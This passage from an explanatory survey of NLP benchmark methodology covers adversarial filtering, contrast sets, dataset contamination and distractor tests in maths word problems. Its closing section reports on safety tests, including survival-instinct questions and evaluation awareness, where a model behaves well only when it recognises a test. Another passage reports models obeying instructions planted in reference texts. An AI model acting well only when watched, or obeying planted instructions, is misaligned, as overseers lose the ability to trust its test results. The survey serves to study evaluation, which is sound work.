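3. Delete the examples that a large enough share of the classifiers label correctly.
4. Repeat until a round removes few examples.

They filtered the validation sets of MultiNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice datasets in this way with each of 18 models, then tested separately trained versions of all 18 on the remaining examples.

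The filtered sets were harder for nearly all the models, and filtering with a stronger model made them harder still. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set. After filtering with a large version of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT and the strongest of the 18 models, none scored above 45%. Guessing gets about a third of the answers right.

The ranking of the models depended on which model had filtered the data. When a model's own pre-trained version had done the filtering, the model fell several places in almost every case and never rose. The tested copy had played no part in the filtering, so the two copies must have shared weaknesses from pre-training. There were similar signs in Adversarial NLI, where RoBERTa, the opponent in rounds 2 and 3, scored well below chance on those rounds while most other models scored near chance.

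Part of the instability is probably noise. On the two NLI datasets, the strongest filters left all 18 models with accuracies between about 35% and 45%, where neighbours in the ranking are on average 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 examples remained, a model with a true accuracy of 40% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance alone could reorder much of the ranking. Phang and colleagues offer this explanation too, but it can't account for the consistent fall of models related to the one used for filtering.

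Filtering also selected examples that people disagree about. Five crowdworkers had labelled each validation pair, and they agreed less on the pairs that stronger filters kept. These pairs may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. If three workers chose "neutral" and two chose "entailment", a model that answers "entailment" is marked wrong, so models' ranking on a test full of such pairs depends largely on how well they predict the majority label. Phang and colleagues don't reject adversarial tests, but they recommend evaluating many different models and not using the score of the model that selected the examples to show how hard a test is.

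### Contrast sets

Another proposal is to build test data without using a model. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts, in most cases the people who had made the dataset, to edit existing test examples slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. An edited example keeps most of the original's wording, including its artefacts, so a model that relies on those artefacts will tend to repeat its old answer.

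One of their pairs tests a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence:

- "They demanded talks with local US commanders."
- "They demanded talks with great urgency."

The phrase beginning with "with" modifies "talks" in the first sentence and "demanded" in the second. A parser that looks only at "demanded talks with" will make the same choice both times and get exactly one right. Its 50% accuracy on such pairs could suggest partial knowledge. Gardner and colleagues therefore also report consistency, the percentage of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. This parser's consistency would be zero.

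They built contrast sets for ten datasets. The table shows four that have one edited version per original. The last column is the product of the two scores, which is the consistency to expect if success on the original and success on the edit were independent.

| Score (%) | Original | Edited | Consistency | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing (phrase attachment) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 29.8 |
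| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| Arguments (for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 77.4 |
| Applying a text to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 15.5 |

Only the parser falls far below the last column. When it got one sentence of a pair right, it was less likely to get the other right, as one would expect of a program that mostly ignores what follows "with". The same type of parser had scored 95.7% on a standard parsing benchmark. On the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves, they scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited versions, so the edits had not made the examples much harder to understand.

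The method's inventors acknowledge its limits. A model that fails a contrast set has a weakness, but passing one doesn't show that it has the skill, because nobody can write every possible edit. Experts have to decide which edits matter for each dataset, and creating 1,000 examples takes about a week of work or more. The researchers also chose not to provide contrast sets for training, because a model could learn new shortcuts from the way the edits are made.

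### Is every word that predicts the label an artefact?

Researchers had usually treated a word as an artefact if it predicted the label for no good reason, like "cat" for contradiction in SNLI. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, went further and argued that in a language understanding task every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Film reviews with the word "amazing" do tend to be positive, but a competent reader knows that the word can also appear in negated or sarcastic sentences, and judges the sentence as a whole. A test of understanding should therefore give no credit for the word alone. For every word x and each of the k possible labels y, it should satisfy

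p(y | x) = 1/k

Human writers make this almost impossible. The paper models their habits as a rule for discarding sentences. Suppose a writer would by chance come up with 100 positive and 100 negative sentences containing "amazing", but discards a share r of the negative ones. The share of positive sentences is then

p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is a half, 100 positive and 50 negative sentences remain, so two thirds are positive. Collecting more sentences in the same way doesn't change that share.

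A larger dataset makes small biases easier to detect. With two labels, a word that occurs n times shows a reliable bias if one label's share is above 1/2 + z/(2√n), where z sets how strict the test is and needs to be about 5 for a vocabulary as large as SNLI's. A word that occurs 100 times must therefore appear with one label more than 75% of the time, but a word that occurs 10,000 times only more than 52.5%. The paper's abstract says that datasets will "increasingly deviate" from the ideal as they grow, but by its own formula the size of the bias stays the same and only the evidence for it grows. The researchers found many slightly biased words in SNLI, including "for" and "to".

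Their analysis also applies to contrast sets. If an edit changes the label half the time, regardless of the words in the text, either label is equally likely afterward and earlier correlations disappear. An edit that always changes the label does not have this effect. Gardner and colleagues checked two of the 2020 contrast sets. In the set of yes-or-no questions, a typical word appeared with a changed label 43% of the time, and almost no word in the edited questions still predicted the answer. In the set of film reviews, the label always changed, and the edited reviews had about as many predictive words as the originals.

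Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, replied that balancing single words is too little and balancing everything is too much. Their example is a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise the pairs, and it will then call "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good". To prevent this, the dataset would also have to balance pairs of words, with "very good" appearing as often with a negative label as with a positive one, and a model could then learn nothing from it. Likewise, if a dataset of longer texts balances every combination of words up to the length of its longest text, no text in it predicts its label.

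They also argue that models need some of these correlations to understand text well, because people rarely state everything they mean. A reader has to assume by default that someone who gets a gift is happy, or that a question about the president refers to the current one, and a model has to learn the same defaults.

This second argument is about training more than testing. A balanced test stops a model from scoring well by assuming the usual case every time, but it doesn't erase what the model knows about gifts. The first argument does apply to tests, but Gardner and colleagues asked only for single features, mostly words, to be balanced, and admitted that where to draw the line is somewhat arbitrary. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balancing removes the shortcuts and keeps the signal, and they accept that removing some shortcuts helps.

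Neither side's argument covers the shortcuts that models learned from the stress tests. In the negation test, every hypothesis contains "false", so each label accounts for about a third of the word's occurrences, which meets the 2021 paper's requirement. A model can still learn to ignore the phrase containing "false", because that shortcut doesn't depend on any correlation with the label.

### AdvRACE: four attacks on one dataset

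If one rule is too narrow, a benchmark could combine several. Si, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, did this with RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions from examinations. Their AdvRACE has four versions of the 4,934 test questions, none of them aimed at a particular model:

- AddSent inserts two distractors at random places in the passage. Each combines an altered copy of the question with one of the wrong options.
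- CharSwap swaps neighbouring letters inside important words.
- Distractor extraction replaces the wrong options with pieces of text from the passage.
- Distractor generation replaces them with options written by a language model.

People answered 90% to 96% of questions correctly in samples of 50. The researchers then trained RoBERTa on RACE plus altered copies of a quarter of the training data, first with one attack at a time and then with all four.

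| Accuracy (%) of RoBERTa, by attack used in training | Tested on original RACE | On AddSent | On CharSwap | On extraction | On generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 62.3 | 69.4 | 48.8 | 68.9 |
| AddSent | 82.1 | 88.0 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 66.6 |
| CharSwap | 81.5 | 57.8 | 74.1 | 44.9 | 67.2 |
| Extraction | 80.0 | 76.2 | 66.4 | 89.4 | 73.3 |
| Generation | 81.1 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 86.5 |
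| All four | 81.0 | 88.0 | 75.4 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

Training against one attack always helped against that attack. In the twelve tests on a different attack, scores fell in eight and rose in four. The largest of these four gains, 13.9 points, was on AddSent after training with extracted options, perhaps because choosing whatever matches the passage leads to wrong answers on both. Training against either of the two attacks that replace options also helped against the other.

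Training on all four attacks raised every adversarial score, but three ended up higher than the score on unaltered questions. An attack shouldn't make questions easier, so Si and colleagues looked for shortcuts. They inserted each question and its correct answer into the passage, which should have helped. The model without adversarial training scored 95.8%. The one trained on AddSent scored 19.7%, and the one trained on all four attacks scored 11.3%, both below the 25% expected from guessing. Both adversarially trained models had apparently learned to reject any option that appears next to a copy of the question.

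The replaced options had a different flaw, in that a model could often choose correctly without the passage or question. RoBERTa trained and tested on the options alone scored 39.8% on the original data, 73.8% with extracted options and 83.7% with generated ones. With generated options, RoBERTa scored only slightly higher, 86.5%, when it was given all the text. In both attacks, a program supplies the three wrong options and a person wrote the right one, so a model can often identify the answer by its style. This may also be why training on either attack helped with the other.

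### Constructions that a model has or hasn't trained on

What the AddSent questions in AdvRACE test depends on what a model has trained on. RoBERTa scored 62.3% without ever having trained on such distractors, which exposed a weakness in how it reads. The model that scored 88.0% had trained on thousands of them, so for that model AddSent was an ordinary test set from a familiar source. Scores from models trained this way are far more likely to reflect how the distractors were constructed.

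Dynabench deals with this by starting new rounds, although each round becomes training data once it is over, and its writers' habits may carry over to the next. Contrast sets deal with it by including no training examples. If a program made the test examples, keeping them secret is not enough, because anyone who knows the rule can generate more like them. Si and colleagues published their code and recommend it for other datasets. A developer could train on all four attacks without seeing a test question, as Si and colleagues did. They did not also train on each set of three attacks and test on the fourth, which would have kept the tested attack unfamiliar.

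## 2023–2026: Distractor tests and fine-tuning in large language models

Researchers knew what most of the models discussed so far had trained on, because they had run the task training themselves. This is much harder to know for large language models. A developer trains such a model on a vast collection of text and then on examples of many tasks, and users give it new tasks by describing them in a prompt. Few developers publish all of their training data. Adversarial SQuAD and the NLI stress tests have been public since 2017 and 2018, so a model that does well on them today may have learned to ignore irrelevant text, or it may have trained on the tests.

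### Searching training data for the older tests

Contamination is the presence of test data in a model's training data. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) write in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that the worst case is training a model on a benchmark's test examples and then evaluating it on the same benchmark. They write that nobody knows how common this is, because contamination is hard to measure.

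A few labelled examples might be enough to raise a model's test score, since ESIM needed only 100 to recover on the negation test. *Task Contamination* (2023) looked for examples of RTE, an older NLI dataset, in the fine-tuning data of two chat models built on Meta's LLaMA. It found 33 in Vicuna's data and none in Alpaca's. Vicuna did 10.6% better than LLaMA on RTE, and Alpaca did 3.1% better. The rest of their fine-tuning data also differed, so the 33 examples may explain only part of Vicuna's larger gain.

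*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) searched the pre-training data of OLMo, a model whose developers publish that data. Pre-training is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The last column in the table measures how familiar a dataset's text seems to be to the model, based on the words to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Values closer to zero suggest that the model was trained on the text.

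| | Premises found (%) | Hypotheses of 13 or more words found | Familiarity to OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 21 | 18 of 448 | −1.88 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 72 | 10 of 273 | −1.07 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 71 | 5 of 218 | −1.03 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 34 | 3 of 228 | −1.49 |

Both methods find the most overlap with the training data in the same datasets. But the overlap is mainly in the premises, which are passages that existed before the tests were written, and a premise alone doesn't reveal the label. Only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses appeared in the training data, and finding one there doesn't prove that its label was next to it.

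However, the search covers only pre-training data, and labelled examples are more likely to be in the later fine-tuning data, as they were for Vicuna. It also finds only exact matches, so it would miss newly generated examples that follow the pattern of a test such as the negation test.

Another check in the same paper shows how easily such evidence can mislead. Qwen3.8-27B had to fill in a word missing from each example, and on the first round of Adversarial NLI it gave the exact word 67.5% of the time. The figure was 34.0% when the model couldn't copy the missing word from the other sentence. Even a model that had never seen the dataset could easily guess some of those words.

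Overlap between test and training data doesn't necessarily raise scores. *Lost in Inference* (2024) reports virtually no score inflation from contamination on NLI benchmarks for two models trained from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. This result is fairly reassuring for MultiNLI but less informative for Adversarial NLI, where almost every example shares a run of eight words or word pieces with the training data. If any overlap counts as contamination, hardly any clean examples remain for comparison.

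*A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) makes the stronger claim that models would still struggle with Adversarial NLI even if they had seen some of its examples in training, because people wrote the examples to be difficult. The earlier results don't support this, since RoBERTa improved greatly after training on other examples from the same three rounds. The paper argues more convincingly that text overlap doesn't necessarily mean a model has seen the labels.

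*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) rebuilt the negation test for large language models with six phrases instead of one, choosing a phrase at random for each MultiNLI pair. Two are the phrases that Naik and colleagues used, and the new ones include "and up is not down" and "and no square is a circle". Learning to ignore only "and false is not true" therefore gives a model little help on this test. However, one of the new phrases is a claim that history never changes, which is not true in every possible situation, so the label is no longer logically guaranteed to stay the same for every pair. Researchers could also use the six phrases in a retraining experiment, training a model on five and testing it on the sixth.

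### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Work on distractors moved to mathematics after 2022. Most of the tests start from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems that require a few steps of arithmetic. These problems suit distractor tests because each has a single numerical answer, and it's usually easy to see whether an added sentence affects it.

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built the GSM-IC dataset by making many versions of 100 GSM8K problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added. In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, each bar lasts two months, and the question is how much she spends on soap in a year. The correct answer is $48, but when the problem also said that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturizer every ten months, the model answered $96, $960 or $192, depending on the prompting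 method.

The sentences come from templates that vary in three ways: whether the sentence's topic fits the problem, whether the person it mentions is connected to someone in the problem, and whether its number is similar in size to the others. The templates produced 58,052 problems, and the researchers tested models on a sample of 4,000. They mainly used Codex, an OpenAI model, with one solved example in the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompts show the solution step by step, least-to-most prompts first break the problem into smaller questions, and program prompts have the model write code.

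The researchers also tried two remedies that involve no training. They put an irrelevant sentence, "Liz has 4 peaches", into the solved example, and they told the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information".

| Accuracy (%) of Codex | Original problems | Irrelevant sentence added | Same, with distractor in the solved example | Same, with instruction instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
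| Least to most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| Program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 62.2 | 56.7 |

With chain-of-thought prompts, the example closed 19% of the performance gap, the instruction closed 24%, and the two together closed only 25%. Neither caused a clear loss on ordinary GSM8K problems.

The instruction is informative because it contains no distractor, so the model can't learn from it how the templates work. Part of the original failure therefore probably came from assuming that every number in a problem is needed. That assumption is reasonable for a model trained on many school problems, which normally include only the information a student needs. However, most of the gap remained even after the prompt warned that the assumption might be wrong.

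The sentence about the peaches also didn't come from the test templates, so the second remedy is a small test of whether an example of one distractor helps with others. Liz has no connection to the people in the example problem, but accuracy rose more on distractors about someone connected to the problem's characters (5.3 points) than on those about strangers (3.6 points). The first group had been harder, so it had more room to improve.

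Shi and colleagues also report the share of the 100 problems that the model solved in every version, which was 6% with chain-of-thought prompting and 18% with least-to-most prompting. These scores make the model look worse than it is, for the same reason that people seemed to do badly on AddSent. Each problem has about 40 versions in the sample. A model with a 98% chance of solving each version, and independent errors, would solve all 40 only 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45).

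### Details that sound relevant

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used irrelevant details that sound as if they belong in the calculation, unlike a neighbour's shampoo in a problem about the cost of Maria's soap. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They then built a second set, GSM-NoOp, by adding a clause that requires no operation.

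In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
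| Llama-3-8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data and don't reason formally. They also put eight solved GSM-NoOp problems in the prompt, each with a detail that the solution ignores. Llama-3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This contrasts with the gain on GSM-IC, though the models and distractors were different. Ignoring Liz's peaches may be easier to learn from examples than ignoring small kiwis, because a person with five kiwis too small to sell would subtract them.

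The paper also says that fine-tuning could not easily solve the problem, but its fine-tuning experiment doesn't test this because it used longer problems without irrelevant details. The researchers trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one additional clause that affects the answer. The model improved slightly on problems of that kind and got worse on problems with two such clauses.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, one of two 2026 papers that re-examined these datasets, tested another claim by Mirzadeh and colleagues, that changing only the names and numbers in problems makes models less accurate. With a stricter statistical method, the effect was significant for only 8 of 20 models, and for several of these the larger numbers in the new problems explained part or all of it. The criticism applies to the main dataset, not to GSM-NoOp, where the losses are much larger. On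 GSM-NoOp, o1-preview's accuracy fell 15 points to 77.4%, and with 100 independent problems the standard error of that score would be about 4 points.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) added a control that the original lacked. An added clause makes a problem longer and gives it another number, and either change could confuse a model. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 propose new irrelevant clauses, and for each one they wrote a filler clause with the same number in a context that doesn't suggest a calculation. If a model does worse with the proposed clause than with the filler, the clause's meaning must be the cause.

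Adding neutral padding to GSM-Symbolic problems lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, so extra text alone hardly reduces accuracy.

### More distractors, and training on them

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark GSM-DC to control the exact number of distractors. It represents each problem as a graph whose points are quantities and whose arrows show which quantity depends on which. The solution follows one path through the graph. A program adds distractors, which are quantities off that path, and then turns the graph into sentences about how many shops of various kinds there are on different campuses.

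On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from one to fifteen lowered the step accuracy of Grok-3-Beta from 43% to 19% and that of GPT-4.1 from 26% to 2%. Step accuracy requires every intermediate equation to be right. Accuracy on the final answer also fell but stayed relatively high. The benchmark's arithmetic is unusual because it keeps only the remainder after division by five, so 4 × 4 = 1. This rule and the strict format may account for part of the low scores, since GPT-4.1 scored only 26% even with one distractor.

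The paper describes the decline with a power law, in which the error rate E depends on the number of distractors m:

E ∝ m^δ

It gives δ ≈ 0.49 for Grok-3-Beta on five-step problems, which doesn't fit the scores. Grok's error rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.42, and solving 15^δ = 1.42 gives δ ≈ 0.13. With an exponent of 0.49, the error would have risen by a factor of 3.8, to more than 200%. The general finding that distractors do more harm in longer problems doesn't depend on the formula.

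Yang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on 30,000 problems. They trained separate copies on problems with no distractors, few, a medium number, many, and a mixture of these numbers. The table below shows the share of the gap closed, with the copy trained without distractors as the baseline.

| Step accuracy (%), by distractors in training | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors | Share of the gap closed | Longer problems with distractors |
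|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | – | 13.2 |
| Few | 67.3 | 64.8 | 63% | 6.9 |
| Medium number | 69.4 | 65.8 | 65% | 7.2 |
| Many | 82.3 | 78.0 | 91% | 18.6 |
| Mixed | 78.1 | 73.2 | 81% | 15.3 |

Training on many distractors closed nearly the whole gap without lowering the score on clean problems, which would be Outcome 1 in an inoculation experiment. It also helped on problems with other numbers of distractors. The copy trained on many distractors scored 78.4% on problems with few distractors and 76.3% on problems with many, while the copy trained on few scored 67.2% and 60.6%.

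The researchers conclude that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than their variety, but their mixed set varies only in the number of distractors. In all four training sets with distractors, each distractor is a sentence of the form "the number of each X equals ...", about a quantity that the answer doesn't depend on. A model can ignore all of these by tracing back from the question to the quantities it needs. This skill is useful and more general than ignoring the last sentence, but it doesn't help a model decide what to do about small kiwis, which do belong to a quantity it needs. Wang and Bansal, who found that variety mattered a great deal, varied the distractors' position and the fake answers.

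The copy trained on few distractors lost almost 15 points on clean problems, even though its training problems were the closest to clean ones. On longer problems with distractors, it did worse than the copy that had never trained on distractors. These results suggest that the training sets differed in more than how much practice they gave in ignoring distractors. For instance, problems with many distractors contain more sentences and relations, which may make them better training material.

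### Whether resistance carries over to other distractors

None of these results shows whether a model trained on one kind of distractor resists a different kind. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) came closest by testing three kinds side by side. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, uses eleven existing tests, including document search, competition mathematics and customer service with software tools. Before each question it inserts a random document, a random conversation, or a "hard negative", a misleading text that a language model wrote for that question.

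Gemini-2.5-Pro, Google's strongest model in the comparison, averaged 77.8 without distractors, 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with random conversations and 48.0 with hard negatives. Hard negatives lowered its score only from 87.7 to 83.2 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, one of the document tests. Irrelevant text therefore hurt a strong 2025 model much less in mathematics than one might expect from the 2024 GSM-NoOp scores, although AIME uses different problems and its distractors are built differently.

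The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 80% in average score, depends on its use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. The 80% fall is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3. Most of that fall comes from one customer service test, where its score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The arithmetic mean of the same eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or by 45%.

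Even before any special training, resistance to one kind of distractor was a poor guide to resistance to another:

| MultihopRAG score | No distractor | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |

Gemini almost completely ignored random documents but followed the tailored ones, while DeepSeek-R1 did the reverse. This suggests that ignoring irrelevant text is not a single skill, since the two models had trouble with different kinds.

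Lee and colleagues then trained models to resist distractors in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning, the method in most of the experiments above, shows the model correct answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. The third method adds a reward when the model picks out the helpful information as it reasons.

| Average of Qwen3-4B on the eleven tests | Random document | Random conversation | Hard negative |
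|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.7 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.2 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the answer | 38.1 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| Same, with reward for helpful information | 44.7 | 40.8 | 33.4 |

(The paper gives 55.5 instead of 44.7, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores it lists is 44.7, and its other averages in this table are correct.)

Supervised fine-tuning was meant to improve Qwen3-4B's accuracy when distractors were present, but it lowered it. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. Extra training puts far more abilities at risk in a large language model than it did in BiDAF, whose only task was answering SQuAD questions. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B lost accuracy on science questions, competition mathematics and document search, so its low scores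 are a poor measure of how well it had learned to ignore distractors.

The gains from reinforcement learning also don't show whether the model learned something that transfers to new kinds of distractor. The training set contains the same three kinds as the test, and the researchers generated its hard negatives by the same procedure. They took the random documents and conversations from other sources and checked that no examples overlapped, which shows that the model had not memorised particular texts. With the data they already have, they could test whether it had learned something more general by training only on random documents and conversations and testing on hard negatives.

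A distractor can also be an instruction. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when a reference text contains something that reads like an instruction, but the user has asked for something else. Larger models were often less robust, by up to 30 points, which may be because they are usually better at following instructions and so follow the wrong ones too. Reinforcement learning improved robustness by up to 15.5% without making the models worse at following instructions generally. Learning to leave Liz's peaches out of a sum gives a model no practice with this problem, because the detail about the peaches isn't an instruction.

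### Training every model before comparing them

When nobody can tell how much training each model has had on similar tasks, one solution is to fine-tune every model on the same examples of a task before comparing scores. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes this approach, called train-before-test. Without it, a model may rank higher because it had more of this training, not because it is better. The paper cites earlier work in which fine-tuning first gave a more consistent measure of performance.

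Suppose model A scores 70 on a reading test and model B scores 62, but A's developer had already trained it on thousands of similar questions. After both models train on the same 5,000 questions, A scores 72 and B scores 76. A's initial lead came from its earlier training on similar questions, and B is the better choice for anyone who can fine-tune it.

Train-before-test resembles inoculation but has a different purpose. Inoculation compares a model before and after fine-tuning to explain why it failed, while train-before-test compares models with one another and treats the effect of fine-tuning as something to remove. On an ordinary benchmark, what the models learn from fine-tuning therefore matters little, provided that they all benefit equally.

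If researchers trained ten models on examples containing "and false is not true" before the negation test, all ten might learn to ignore the phrase. Their scores would then be close to their MultiNLI scores, and the comparison would no longer show which models cope with unfamiliar text. A fair comparison on a challenge dataset would need to train models on some constructions and test them on others.

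Another problem, according to the 2026 paper, is that the result depends on the training data. The same model can score very differently after fine-tuning on different sets of reasoning problems. Some benchmarks also lack suitable training data. MMLU, for example, tests general knowledge, but its training data focus on reading comprehension. The paper's method needs no training set because it uses reinforcement learning at test time.

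### Safety tests and evaluation awareness

Three of the tests in NoisyBench concern a model's behaviour more than its ability. Two contain questions about self-awareness and survival instinct, and the third, BBQ, measures social bias. In Lee and colleagues' results table, Gemini-2.5-Pro's BBQ score fell from 94.0 to 90.0 with random documents and to 60.5 with hard negatives. Their text, however, cites the fall to 60.5 when reporting that even random text is enough to cause misalignment.

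Random text had large effects on the survival instinct questions, where the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 84.7 to 49.5. Such questions usually offer two answers, so a model that guessed would score about 50. The model may have become confused without becoming more inclined to preserve itself.

Supervised fine-tuning against distractors raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score from 41.0 to 76.1 on the survival instinct questions with hard negatives. The model may have become less easily distracted, or it may have learned which answer to give to such questions.

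A better score on a safety test may also come from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well whenever it notices a test can improve its score without changing its behaviour elsewhere. As with BiDAF's rule about the last sentence, the model responds to a sign of how researchers built the test. A multiple-choice question about survival instinct is an obvious example. Researchers can check for evaluation awareness by measuring the same behaviour in situations that look like ordinary use, much as Jia and Liang moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph.

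An increase in evaluation awareness after safety training doesn't prove that the safety training caused it, because any training that makes a model more capable in general could also make it better at recognising tests. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to give a second copy of the model the same amount of additional training on other tasks, then compare how often each copy recognises a test and how each behaves when it doesn't.
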